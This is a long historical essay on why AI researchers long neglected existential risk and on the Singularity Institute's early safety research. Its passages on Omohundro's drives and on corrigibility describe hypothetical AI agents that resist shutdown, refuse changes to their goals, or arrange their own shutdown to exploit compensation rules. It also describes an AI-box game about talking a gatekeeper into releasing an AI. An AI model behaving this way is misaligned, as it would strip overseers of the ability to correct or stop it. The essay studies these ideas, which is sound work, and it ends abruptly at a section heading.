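In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls entering AI largely because he feared human extinction. As far as he knows, only one person had done so before him, his former internship supervisor Owain Evans. In 2013, Krueger joined the University of Montreal for a master's degree in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He kept quiet about his fear at first because he didn't know how people would react. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, he answered, "I think it will eat the earth," and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

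One of Krueger's supervisors was Yoshua Bengio, a leading figure in deep learning who later became a prominent advocate for work on the risk. After Bostrom's book came out, Bengio explained the alarm by saying that "people read too much science fiction". He sent the research group a radio interview in which he played down the danger, and Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. Another 66 emails followed, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger describes this as coming out of the closet, and says that virtually everyone he talked to then mocked him or called him crazy.

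This is only Krueger's recollection of events more than a decade earlier, and he has campaigned on the subject ever since. It also shows that the penalty could be milder than people feared. His supervisor argued with him at length, and Krueger went on to a doctorate and a professorship. In an email from the time, which he quotes, he told the group that the study of such risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". This suggests he thought concern about reputation was holding his colleagues back.

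### Papers that described only benefits

Publishing habits in computer science also discouraged work on existential risk. In 2018 Brent Hecht and eleven colleagues complained, in a passage that Critch and Krueger quote, that computing researchers praised the expected benefits of their work to society. They compared this to a medical profession that wrote only about a treatment's benefits and ignored its side effects, however serious. They proposed that peer reviewers require papers and grant proposals to consider negative effects as well as positive ones.

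Without such a rule, a researcher who described the possible harms of a new method was raising an objection to their own work that no reviewer had asked for and that rival papers did not contain. Researchers therefore tended to leave out every kind of harm, including loss of privacy and injuries caused by mistakes. Extinction was much harder to write about than these, because a paper on speech recognition, for example, had no natural place for it.

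In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, began requiring presenters to submit a statement on the broader impact of their research, including any negative effects, according to *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of AI ethics in China and Europe. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) examined 88 of that year's papers that included a statement, all on adversarial machine learning, the study of how to fool AI systems and how to defend them. Only 45 discussed negative effects on society, and 36 gave a specific example of how someone might use the work. Researchers in that speciality think about misuse as part of their work, so the result shows how unfamiliar the exercise was.

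The question has since become routine. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, a November 2026 paper on an unrelated topic, includes the conference's standard checklist, which has a question on whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. Authors who answer no should explain why. The checklist's examples of harm are disinformation, fake profiles, surveillance, unfair decisions, and threats to privacy and security, but not loss of control over an AI system. The old habit therefore explains why computer scientists wrote so little about harm in general, but dropping it did not by itself lead them to write about extinction.

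### The reputation trap

These causes reinforced each other. Established researchers stayed away from existential risk because most of the writing on it looked amateurish. That left the writing to people with no scientific reputation to lose, many of whom had no technical training. The writing still looked amateurish to established researchers who glanced at it a few years later, so they stayed away too. This cycle could continue even if everyone judged each paper fairly. As late as 2020, Critch and Krueger described a large volume of thinking on the subject, much of it still informal or non-technical.

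The philosopher Huw Price calls such a situation a "reputation trap". In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) explains that people outside the trap avoid the subject for fear of falling in, while those inside can't argue their way out because colleagues already consider them disreputable. Price co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In spring 2012 he remarked to Rees, another founder, who had written about the visionary fringe nine years earlier, that people considered some of the subjects they planned to study "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that this was why the project was important. They decided to use Cambridge's reputation, and their own, to offset the subjects' poor reputation.

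Price's main example is cold fusion. In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced signs of nuclear fusion near room temperature, but others could not reproduce their results. Since then, Price argues, respectable physicists have avoided the subject so thoroughly that they do not consider new evidence. In 2015 two Swedish physicists submitted a paper on how such reactions might work, and they reported that the journal's editors declined to have it reviewed. Price thinks a failure to replicate can justify only a provisional rejection.

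The example also supports the other side, because the failed replications were a good reason for doubt. Nobody could run a comparable test of AI risk, so its poor reputation in 2005 depended much more on who was making the claim and how little technical work they had produced.

Public concern from Russell and other leading AI scientists later weakened the stigma but did not remove it. In 2023, an editorial in *Nature* still dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and called for discussion of present harms instead. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) objected that the journal could not have had the expertise to be so sure. The week after the editorial, an article in *The Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the claims sounded closer to religion than to research. Lanier had made a similar comparison in 2015.

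### Was the field right about the work?

Reputation is a quick and usually reliable way to decide what to read, even though the trap it creates sounds unjust. Price accepts that far more fringe proposals have come to nothing than have been vindicated. Burden and colleagues, who are sympathetic to work on AI risk, call Rees's early scepticism "perfectly reasonable" because the claims about superintelligence were still speculative. They also report that Yudkowsky considers most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, so AI scientists who read it when it was new and were unimpressed had reached a judgement he later shared.

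That verdict was about the papers, though, and the question did not depend on them. A scientist who distrusted mailing lists could have read Wiener's essay in a library. Yudkowsky made a similar point when Horgan asked why he was wrong to call the singularity escapist. He replied that nobody can forecast facts by psychoanalysing the people who believe in them, since some people will be escapist whether or not an intelligence explosion is possible. He said that the rational way to find out whether there are goblins in a closet is to open the door and look, rather than decide there are none because only foolish people believe in goblins.

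This is logically right, but it doesn't help a busy researcher choose which of many possibilities to investigate. Price proposes choosing by the size of the possible damage, so that the worse the outcome, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His rough standard is commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one accident in ten million flights. He suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the risk that people should accept from a technology that could end the species. No AI scientist in 2005 had grounds to be confident that the risk from general AI was that low.

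Price's rule also has a drawback, since anyone can make a claim pass it by describing a terrible enough outcome. It gives somebody a reason to examine the claim, but it doesn't give any particular researcher a reason to drop other work and do it. The field was probably right about most of the early writing it saw, but it was wrong to treat bad papers as evidence that the subject had no substance. They could equally have been a reason for someone better qualified to write a good one, though no individual scientist stood to gain from doing so.

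### A hundred researchers

Raising an awkward subject is less risky for a professor's reputation once another professor has done it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will, which is the point where the benefits of joining in start to exceed the costs. His main example was a riot, but he thought the model also applied to strikes, the adoption of new inventions and walking out of boring lectures. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it. By the same reasoning, doctoral students should have higher thresholds than professors for speaking up about AI.

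Here is his example with researchers in place of rioters and invented numbers. Suppose 100 researchers privately worry about existential risk, and each will say so publicly once enough of the others have. One has a threshold of 0 and will speak even if nobody else does. Another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. The first researcher speaks, which is enough for the one with a threshold of 1. Two have now spoken, so the one with a threshold of 2 does too, and this continues until all 100 have spoken.

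If one researcher's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first researcher still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so nobody follows. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51, yet the number of speakers falls from 100 to one. An outsider would conclude that the first group was deeply alarmed and that the second had a single outlier, although the two groups hold almost identical views.

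Granovetter writes the rule as r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the proportion who have spoken by round t and F(x) is the proportion whose threshold is x or less. The process stops when r(t + 1) = r(t). In the second group this happens at 1 per cent, because only one researcher in a hundred has a threshold of 1 per cent or less. Granovetter concludes that it is hazardous to infer what individuals think from what a group does.

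A real field is unlikely to depend so heavily on one person. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that Granovetter's original article did not test the model against evidence and that it assumes people follow their thresholds exactly. In their simulations, people sometimes acted too early, failed to act, or stopped after starting. At one setting, an average error rate of about 3 per cent was enough to largely remove the extreme sensitivity to who was in the group, because someone would eventually act before reaching their threshold and others could then follow. They still agree with Granovetter that a group can get stuck at a level of action that does not match what its members want.

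The example also assumes that the other 99 researchers are worried, but there is little evidence that AI scientists around 2005 were hiding concern. Michie's poll found a good deal of concern, but it dates from 1972 and did not show that anyone was afraid to discuss it. On the 2009 panel, McAllester was open about his worry, and Selman remembered the mood as one of disbelief.

Krueger's experience in Montreal supports this. Before he arrived, he thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry, might welcome AI replacing humanity, or might not have thought about the risk. He met a few who welcomed the replacement, but according to *Diary of a Doomer*, most hadn't thought about the risk, so they had no concern to hide.

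Thresholds may have mattered earlier, when researchers decided whether a subject was worth an afternoon's reading. Someone who waits for respected colleagues to take up a question before looking at it has no secret opinion to reveal, because the stigma takes effect before they consider the argument. Krueger's labmates fit this description better than they fit a crowd waiting for someone to speak first. They seemed surprised by his prediction, and also that he had a view on the matter at all.

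## How neglect shaped the first safety research

Most of the people who thought about the risk before 2014 had no university department or government grant. They relied on private donations and published mainly on their own websites. Since no existing system was close to posing the danger they feared, they reasoned about an idealised one.

### Money and staff

Brian and Sabine Atkins gave the Singularity Institute its first money. From April 2001, other donors could deduct their gifts from their US taxes. In the announcement, which appears in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that the institute was analysing AI that could redesign itself and beginning to "evangelize" Friendly AI to others working on AI.

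The institute did this work with very little money. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax filings, puts its balance at the end of 2004 at about $32,000. The institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2005, and began to report salaries for its officers only in 2006, when larger donors arrived. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000. In 2009 a former contractor turned out to have stolen $118,803, more than a fifth of that year's budget. An intern discovered the theft, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

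Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011. According to his notes (Karnofsky, 2011), the institute had four salaried employees, who earned between $36,000 and $80,000, with Yudkowsky earning the most. Visiting fellows got room and board, and some also got $1,500 a month. The institute had received between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which was at least a third of its income.

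The yearly totals from 2010 come from the institute's tax filings, in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

| Year | Income | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $914,898 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $946,356 | $955,744 |
| 2012 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 |
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 |

In each of these years, the institute took in less than the $2 million prize Stanford won in 2005 for its robot car's drive across the Mojave. Because it relied on a few rich supporters, its staff could pursue a question that no grant panel would have funded. They could also keep going for a decade without persuading a single specialist reviewer.

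### The Summits and DeepMind's first investor

In May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford with help from Kurzweil and Thiel. The Summits became annual and attracted AI scientists who would not have joined a transhumanist mailing list. Thrun, whose team had built the winning car, spoke at the first. Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the standard textbook, spoke at the second. Admission was free until 2008, and in 2010 the event made a profit.

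People could speak at a Summit without endorsing the institute's views. In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky told the staff that many impressive people were loosely connected with them but few explicitly endorsed their mission. He was an example himself. In June 2010, GiveWell (2010) told readers that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, but in the same post Karnofsky said he would attend that year's Summit and encouraged others to go.

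Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at that Summit, in San Francisco in August 2010. They were about to start DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general AI. Few investors would then consider such a plan. By Hassabis's account, they wanted to meet Thiel, and at a party at Thiel's house Hassabis started a conversation with him about chess instead of pitching the company. Thiel's venture fund became DeepMind's first major investor. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another of the institute's donors, also invested.

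The Summits were therefore linked to DeepMind's first funding, though the money came from one guest's private fortune and not the institute's budget. Legg was also already familiar with the institute, having argued in the comments under Yudkowsky's essays. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside respectable opinion. By about 2003 the institute had given up its own plan to speed up AGI, but seven years later its conference helped DeepMind get started.

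The institute sold the Summit to Singularity University in December 2012 and turned to mathematical research. Its income from events and other programmes fell from $295,086 in 2012 to $1,203 in 2013.

### A journal without referees

Yudkowsky had trouble finding people to work with. In April 2003 he told a mailing list that the institute needed bright programmers, and that he planned a book on rationality to attract them. In 2006 he began the book as posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had launched. In February 2009 he set up LessWrong, a community site for essays on reasoning, decision theory and AI. By April 2009 he had finished the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to think.

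This worked as a way of recruiting. Many of the institute's visiting fellows first heard of it through LessWrong. Yudkowsky also wrote a novel-length story in which Harry Potter applies the scientific method to magic, and at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 named the story as an early point of contact.

LessWrong also served some of the purposes of a journal. One of the main assumptions behind the institute's work was that a single project could pull far ahead of everyone else by improving its own AI. The fullest debate about this had taken place on the blog Overcoming Bias late in 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it for weeks. Hanson thought that improvements would come from many places and spread, as they do in an economy. Anyone could post objections, and some were good, but AI scientists had no professional reason to read them. The best evidence that any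 did is the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, published in December 2009, which was the first edition to mention Yudkowsky and Friendly AI.

### Reasoning about an ideal agent

What the institute's writers had instead of a machine was a piece of mathematics from economics and statistics. An agent in this sense is anything that chooses actions. It has a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome o a number, and for each action a it calculates

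EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is if the agent takes that action. It then picks the action with the highest total. If one plan certainly scores 4 and another has an even chance of 10 or nothing, the agent takes the second, because its average is 5.

This model suited people who worked alone. It needs no computers or data, and it doesn't specify how the agent works inside, so a result about it seemed to hold for any sufficiently capable system. But isolation only partly explains the choice. Burden and colleagues point out that in the 2000s AI research at large was also moving towards modelling programs as rational agents that maximise expected value. Unlike the early safety researchers, mainstream researchers could check such a model against a program.

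The institute's closest thing to an experiment was a game in which Yudkowsky played an AI that could communicate only by typing, and a volunteer played a gatekeeper who decided whether to let it out. Yudkowsky won twice in 2002 and again in August 2005. His wins are only weak evidence for Vinge's argument that an AI is hard to confine if it can offer advice, because the gatekeepers came from his own online circle and he never published what he had said to them.

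The institute also had its own reason for staying apart from AI scientists. When Karnofsky suggested that its staff prove their ability by building something useful, such as a speech recogniser, they answered that releasing general knowledge about building AGI could be dangerous, since their mission was to make sure somebody built friendly AI before unfriendly AI. He was sceptical of this answer. By withholding such work, the institute also gave up the most direct way to get AI scientists to listen.

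### Friendliness and volition

*Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's 2001 book-length text, assumed that the first AI able to rewrite itself might soon have nearly absolute power over the physical world. People would then have no second chance to correct its goals, so its designers had to make it want to correct them itself. Yudkowsky therefore proposed an AI that would treat friendliness as something it did not yet fully know, rather than as a list of rules. It would take its programmers' statements as evidence and update its idea of friendliness as a scientist updates a hypothesis. The AI could then discover that a mistaken instruction was a poor guide to what the programmer had meant.

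This scheme addresses a weakness of fixed rules like the ones Weld and Etzioni gave their softbots, which protected only what a user had remembered to mention. But the AI still needs a standard for deciding which human statements are evidence of friendliness and which are errors, and people have to supply that standard correctly.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky tried to say what the standard should be. He distinguished a person's decision from their volition using an example of two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Someone who wants the diamond and wrongly believes it is in box A will ask for box A, but in another sense wants box B. He proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want if it were better informed, and act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. One attraction was that the programmers would not impose their own values on everyone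 else.

Burden and colleagues note that the proposal leaves a great deal open, including how much agreement is enough. People who knew more might disagree more sharply, in which case an AI of this kind would do very little. There is also no obvious way to check the AI's answer, since nobody can ask the hypothetical wiser people whose views it predicts. Yudkowsky meant the proposal as a philosophy of design and gave no method for building it.

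### Drives and thresholds

In *Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro, who spoke at the second Summit, asked what an AI would do with almost any goal, rather than what goal it ought to have. His opening example was a robot built to play chess. He argued that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources with no regard for anyone's safety.

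The drives follow from the expected-utility formula. As in the paperclip story, staying switched on and gathering resources both raise the expected score. The agent also judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now. If somebody offers to make the chess robot care about draughts instead, it predicts that it would win fewer chess games and refuses. Omohundro also argued that a system able to improve itself would have reason to remove inconsistencies that keep it from following the formula. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, will pay a little for each exchange and end up where it started.

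That argument shows that consistent preferences are useful to a system that already has preferences over the state of the world, but not that every intelligent system has them. The size of the danger also depends on details that Omohundro's argument leaves out. A chess robot that can only play chess can't think of copying itself, and one with a modest, finite goal may gain too little from extra resources to seek them.

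Yudkowsky's main academic publication of the period was "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He began with the mistake he considered most common, imagining an AI as a kind of person. People expect an AI to be kind or resentful because the only minds they know are human. He thought an AI could be indifferent to people and still destroy them, because they are made of atoms that it could use for something else.

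He distinguished two kinds of failure. In a philosophical failure, designers build what they intended, but their goal turns out to be terrible. In a technical failure, the system does not do what they intended. He illustrated technical failure with a story, possibly a legend, about a neural network trained to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest. It did well on new pictures from the same set but failed on others, because all the tank pictures in the set had been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

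The chapter also gave a reason to expect little warning. In a nuclear pile, each splitting atom sets off others, and the reaction grows or dies out depending on whether the average number is above or below one. Yudkowsky compared an AI in which each self-improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements with one in which it leads to 1.0006. At the lower figure, one improvement produces about 1,700 in all before the process dies out, while at the higher figure the process need never stop. The two programs would look almost the same to an engineer beforehand. This is a sound point about chain reactions, and it explains how steady progress could end in a jump. But he and Hanson argued that winter about whether intelligence behaves like neutrons, and the chapter contains no measurement that could settle the question.

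### The shutdown button

By 2011 the staff were describing one of their main problems as how to build a system that keeps rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal. The obvious safeguard is to have the program accept a rewrite only if it can prove the new version safe. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules out a full version of this safeguard. Roughly, it implies that a consistent system of mathematical rules cannot prove that everything it proves is true. The program therefore can't fully verify a successor that reasons by the same rules. It can verify one that reasons by weaker rules, but after enough rewrites there would be little reasoning ability left.

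At a workshop in November 2012, researchers tried to get around such limits by having a system assign probabilities to statements about its own reasoning. Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, says in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) that Paul Christiano was developing this work further. Thirteen years after the institute took up Friendly AI, the subject still had no standard list of problems. Yudkowsky's next task was to write up the unsolved ones, and he thought he might post a first draft on Facebook.

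In 2014 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong asked whether a utility function could make an agent corrigible, meaning that it lets its makers correct it or shut it down. Suppose the agent expects a score of v from carrying on, and its designers give shutdown a score of s. If s is less than v, the agent gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button, and if s is greater than v, it gains by getting somebody to press it, perhaps by frightening them.

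That suggests making the two exactly equal, so that whenever somebody presses the button, the agent receives the score it could have expected if nobody had. This is meant to remove any reason to prevent or cause a press, but the agent can still gain by causing one, a problem that Burden and colleagues summarise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe plan always scores 10, while a gamble scores 50 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. The gamble averages 5, so the agent ought to prefer the safe plan. But if the agent takes the gamble and arranges for someone to press the button whenever the gamble fails, the only case left without a press scores 50, so the compensation for a press is also 50. The gamble is now worth 50 to the agent, so it takes wild risks and has itself shut down whenever they fail.

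Of all the institute's early work, "Corrigibility" comes closest to ordinary science. It states a problem exactly, tries a plausible solution, shows why it fails, and leaves the problem open. The paper was presented in January 2015 at a workshop of the main AI association's conference, where other AI scientists could see it. Like the earlier work, it was limited in scope, since its result applies only to a system whose designers can write down and edit its utility function.

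### Neglect as a reason to give

The neglect that kept researchers away from AI safety also gave donors a reason to fund those who did work on it. In 2014 almost all the work took place at the institute and at Bostrom's in Oxford, and AI Impacts (2017) estimates that they spent $1.75 million between them. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where a given sum does the most good, favours problems that are large, solvable and neglected, and few problems were more neglected than AI safety.

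The reasoning rests on diminishing returns. If the people in a field do the most valuable work first, each extra dollar pays for something a little less valuable. A common assumption is that the good done grows with the logarithm of the money spent, so that every doubling adds the same amount:

k × log(2 ÷ 1) = k × log(200 ÷ 100).

Raising one field's funding from $1 million to $2 million then does as much good as raising another's from $100 million to $200 million, if both fields have the same k, the constant that stands for how important and solvable a problem is. An extra dollar therefore does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field.

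The formula fails when funding is near zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which would make the first dollar infinitely valuable. A field often needs a minimum number of people before it can make progress, because somebody has to train students and referee papers. Below that number, each dollar may achieve more than the last. The formula also assumes that the best work is funded first, but the field had no agreed list of problems, so nobody knew which work was best.

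The institute was not always short of money, either. In the 2011 interview, its staff had no immediate plans for substantially more funding, although they thought a project to build a friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. In 2013 the institute took in more than twice what it spent. If an organization is short of people or ideas, another $1 million may go mostly unspent.

The timing of a gift matters too. In GiveWell (2011), a correspondence between Karnofsky and Tallinn, Tallinn says he would like to see research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that shut an AGI down if it strays from expected behaviour. He concedes that nobody could judge their value exactly, because nobody knew how long it would be before anyone needed them. Karnofsky answers that this is exactly his issue, having told Tallinn earlier that some of the institute's work was like trying to design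 Facebook before the internet was in use.

Some supporters made a cruder argument, that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. The institute's staff rejected this argument when Karnofsky raised it. Neglected work can also be harmful, and if it is, additional money does the most harm when the field is small.

### Karnofsky's three objections

Karnofsky thought this was a real possibility. In May 2012 he explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute (Karnofsky 2012). His post is still the most thorough criticism of the early research by someone who took the danger seriously. He considered work to reduce the risk of extinction a promising use of money, but he objected to the institute's arguments and to the organisation itself.

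He argued first that a superintelligence with a supposedly friendly utility function would be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent, even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the proof that it was safe. The proof might contain an error, the definition of safety might be wrong, or the machine might have a faulty picture of the world. Cryptographers had made such mistakes for decades on simpler problems. He added that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first, and that this one would risk more on an untested theory than any before it.

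Karnofsky also asked why an AGI had to be an agent at all. Google Maps works out possible routes, scores them and shows the best one, and the user decides whether to drive it. An agent with the same software would calculate the best action and carry it out. As long as programmers keep the calculation separate from the execution, they can leave out the execution, and nothing in the program gives it a reason to deceive anyone. Nearly all existing software worked this way. Karnofsky noted that Omohundro had defined an artificial intelligence as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting, which already assumed that an AI would be an agent. A highly capable tool could also help people solve the problem of friendliness before they built any agent.

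The third objection was that the scenario depended on a sudden jump to general AI. If specialised programs kept improving instead, they would change the world, and people's means of dealing with AGI, so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He also thought that capability and friendliness might be hard to separate, since programmers judged a system such as Siri by whether it helped people. He saw a more than 90 per cent chance that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant.

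Karnofsky was equally critical of the organisation. In his view, it had few impressive endorsements, and its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational without achievements to show for it. They spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. He recommended that donors withhold their money, and suggested that those committed to the cause put it in a fund for later. He did not think that being the only group working on the problem made the institute worth supporting.

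### The institute's replies

Muehlhauser had read a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, and he agreed that its complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing. In the comments under the post, he listed improvements he had made since arriving in 2011. When he telephoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky replied that he had known he could not run an organisation, and that the people he had hoped would do it had not managed to either. Donations had kept the institute running until it found someone who could manage it.

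Yudkowsky accepted that a tool, a machine that gives advice, might be somewhat safer than a machine that acts, but he thought the difference was small. He wrote that getting the mathematics right was not much easier for the tool, however much safer it sounded in English. Another commenter explained that driving directions are harmless because the driver understands them. But if people follow a machine's vast plan for something important without understanding each step, they may carry out something they would never have chosen.

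A systems administrator made a more practical point, based on how he automated tasks. He first wrote a program that answered a question. Once it did so reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible, because he had other work to do.

Karnofsky was right in 2012 that the institute had assumed general AI would be an agent and had hardly defended the assumption. The administrator's comment has held up better as a forecast. Companies first sold large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, as systems that answer questions. Then they connected the models to other software and let them carry out tasks. Customers will pay more for finished work than for advice, so companies had a reason to build agents without any theory about utility.

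Despite the criticism, Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell and had Karnofsky as its executive director, gave the institute $500,000 in 2016 and thought there was a strong chance it would renew the grant.

### What survived deep learning

From 2012 AI scientists had great success with deep neural networks, but the institute's writers had mostly imagined programmers designing a mind, including a place in it where the goal is written down. The makers of a neural network instead choose a measure of error or reward, and a training process adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network scores well. Nobody writes a goal into the network, so the goal architecture of *Creating Friendly AI* can't be used in it, and neither can the shutdown compensation of 2014, which needs a utility function. The work on programs that prove their successors safe has had little application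 either, since a trained network does not use proofs to decide what to do.

Karnofsky's remark about Siri also looks better now than it did. Companies make language models helpful through much the same training that makes them useful, and these models can give sensible accounts of what people value. This removes the old worry that a machine might not be able to learn something as complicated as human values. The other old worry remains, because a system can know what people want and still have been trained to pursue something else.

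The ideas that lasted were those that depended least on how anybody would build the machine. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward, regularly produces systems that collect the reward in ways their designers did not intend. Yudkowsky's tank story may never have happened, but it describes a standard fault of trained networks. Corrigibility became an ordinary term in the field. Researchers can now look for Omohundro's drives in actual systems, where before they could only derive them. The proposal that a machine should be uncertain about its goal and learn it from people came back in a form that works, as a method of training AI on human judgements of its answers. Christiano, who was refining probabilistic logic in 2013, helped develop this method.

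AI scientists with no interest in mailing lists could have done much of this work, and they did do some of it. If the field had taken up Wiener's problem in 1960, it would have found examples of misdirected goals in its own programs. It might still have missed the harder question of what happens when a system can foresee that it will be corrected. Nobody met that problem in practice until much later, but the institute was studying it when hardly anyone else would.

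In December 2020 the institute announced that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in them to make them its main effort. In January 2024 its mission and strategy update put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. The institute now thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time, and it called for an international agreement to stop progress towards AI smarter than people. It spent $6.5 million that year, almost seven times as much as in 2014.

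## Why attitudes began to change between 2012 and 2016

In 2012 the Singularity Institute and Bostrom's institute at Oxford were still doing nearly all the work on how to control general AI. By the summer of 2016, researchers at Google and OpenAI had published a list of safety problems that any machine-learning laboratory could start on. Several events in between might explain the change, including a run of surprising technical results, a best-selling book and a $10 million gift. They came so close together that people still disagree about which mattered most.

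### Results that outran the forecasts

Most of the new results came from deep neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s. Many AI scientists had moved away from them because they needed far more data and computing power than anyone had. From about 2010 researchers could get both, partly thanks to cheap processors made for video games. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won an annual image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The contest used photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled database. People get about 5 per cent of the pictures wrong in a common test based on ImageNet, and by 2015, according to Khatchadourian, Google's network got 4.8 per cent wrong.

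In 2013 DeepMind published the results of a test in which its system played seven Atari video games with no instruction except to improve its score. It beat all earlier programs at six of them and was better than people at three. In a boxing game it learned to pin its opponent down and keep punching. A system that taught itself several games interested AI scientists more than another program that mastered a single game would have, as Deep Blue had with chess. Weeks later Google bought the company, reportedly for half a billion dollars. DeepMind's conditions were that nobody could use its work for espionage or defence, and that an ethics board would oversee the research as it came closer to general AI.

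In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a leading expert on vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told an interviewer that describing the content of an image would be one of the hardest intellectual tasks for a machine, and that it needed another cycle of basic research lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Google's engineers must have nearly finished it when Poggio gave the interview.

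Poggio told Khatchadourian that the network only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. He added that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong, and asked how anyone could decide. His question about understanding was fair, but his forecast had been about describing pictures, and anyone could check a description against the picture.

Tom Mitchell, who had sat on the 2009 panel, explained why success in vision might matter for general AI. He thought general AI was very far off if the brain used a million separate tricks, such as one for smell and another for recognising faces, but that researchers might find all the mechanisms if it used something like twenty-three general ones working together. Vision had not needed a million tricks. Mitchell still did not know how to put the pieces together, but he no longer felt, as he had twenty-five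 years earlier, that there were gaping holes.

DeepMind's system still failed at anything that required long-range planning, knowledge of the world or waiting for a reward, all of which a five-year-old can manage. Experts who had been wrong about vision could still be right about planning, so the results were better evidence against confident forecasts than for any particular date for the arrival of general AI. The company's most famous success came in March 2016, when its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Many specialists had expected people to stay ahead for years. The change in attitude was already well under way before the match.

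### What a chair of the 2009 panel noticed

Bart Selman had co-chaired the panel that saw no urgency in 2009. In slides for a January 2015 conference, he wrote that sentiment had since changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers", and that progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. His main reason was that after more than fifty years machines were beginning to see and hear.

Researchers had spent decades writing programs that could reason, plan and learn by trial and error, assuming that something would "somehow" supply a description of the surroundings, but nothing did. Even the Stanford car that won the desert race in 2005 drove "blind", as Selman put it, presumably because its sensors could measure distances without recognising much of what was there. Once a network could turn camera images into a description, these older techniques became useful in the real world. Selman described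 one project aimed at household robots that recognise what a person is doing from video, anticipate the next step, and plan hundreds of actions to help.

He also thought the success of neural networks supported Moravec's view that the main obstacle was hardware. If an idea from the 1980s had needed only several orders of magnitude more data and computing power to work, other abandoned ideas might too. Progress would then depend less on unpredictable insights and more on computers, which kept getting faster. Selman noted that AI researchers had not foreseen the advance, and that Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing in the field on an unprecedented scale.

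Selman was still cautious about common sense in AI. He showed a sentence from Oren Etzioni's institute in which a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". People know at once that "it" is the table, but in 2015 no program could reliably work this out in such sentences. Selman also saw no consensus on what to do about more capable AI. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had faced immediate risks to themselves and the public, and physical containment had dealt with much of the danger. AI scientists might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but it would be much harder to restrict face recognition or the techniques behind self-driving cars. He preferred safeguards, such as provable limits on what a system can do, or a separate AI module that monitors it.

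Selman gave no figure for his "good fraction". He did not list Bostrom's book or any donor among his reasons, but a scientist explaining a change of mind to colleagues would naturally emphasise scientific results. His reasons concern how soon machines might become more capable, and do little to show that people would struggle to control them. But most AI scientists had dismissed the danger because they thought it was far off, so evidence about the speed of progress weakened their most common objection.

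### The textbook author and the best-seller

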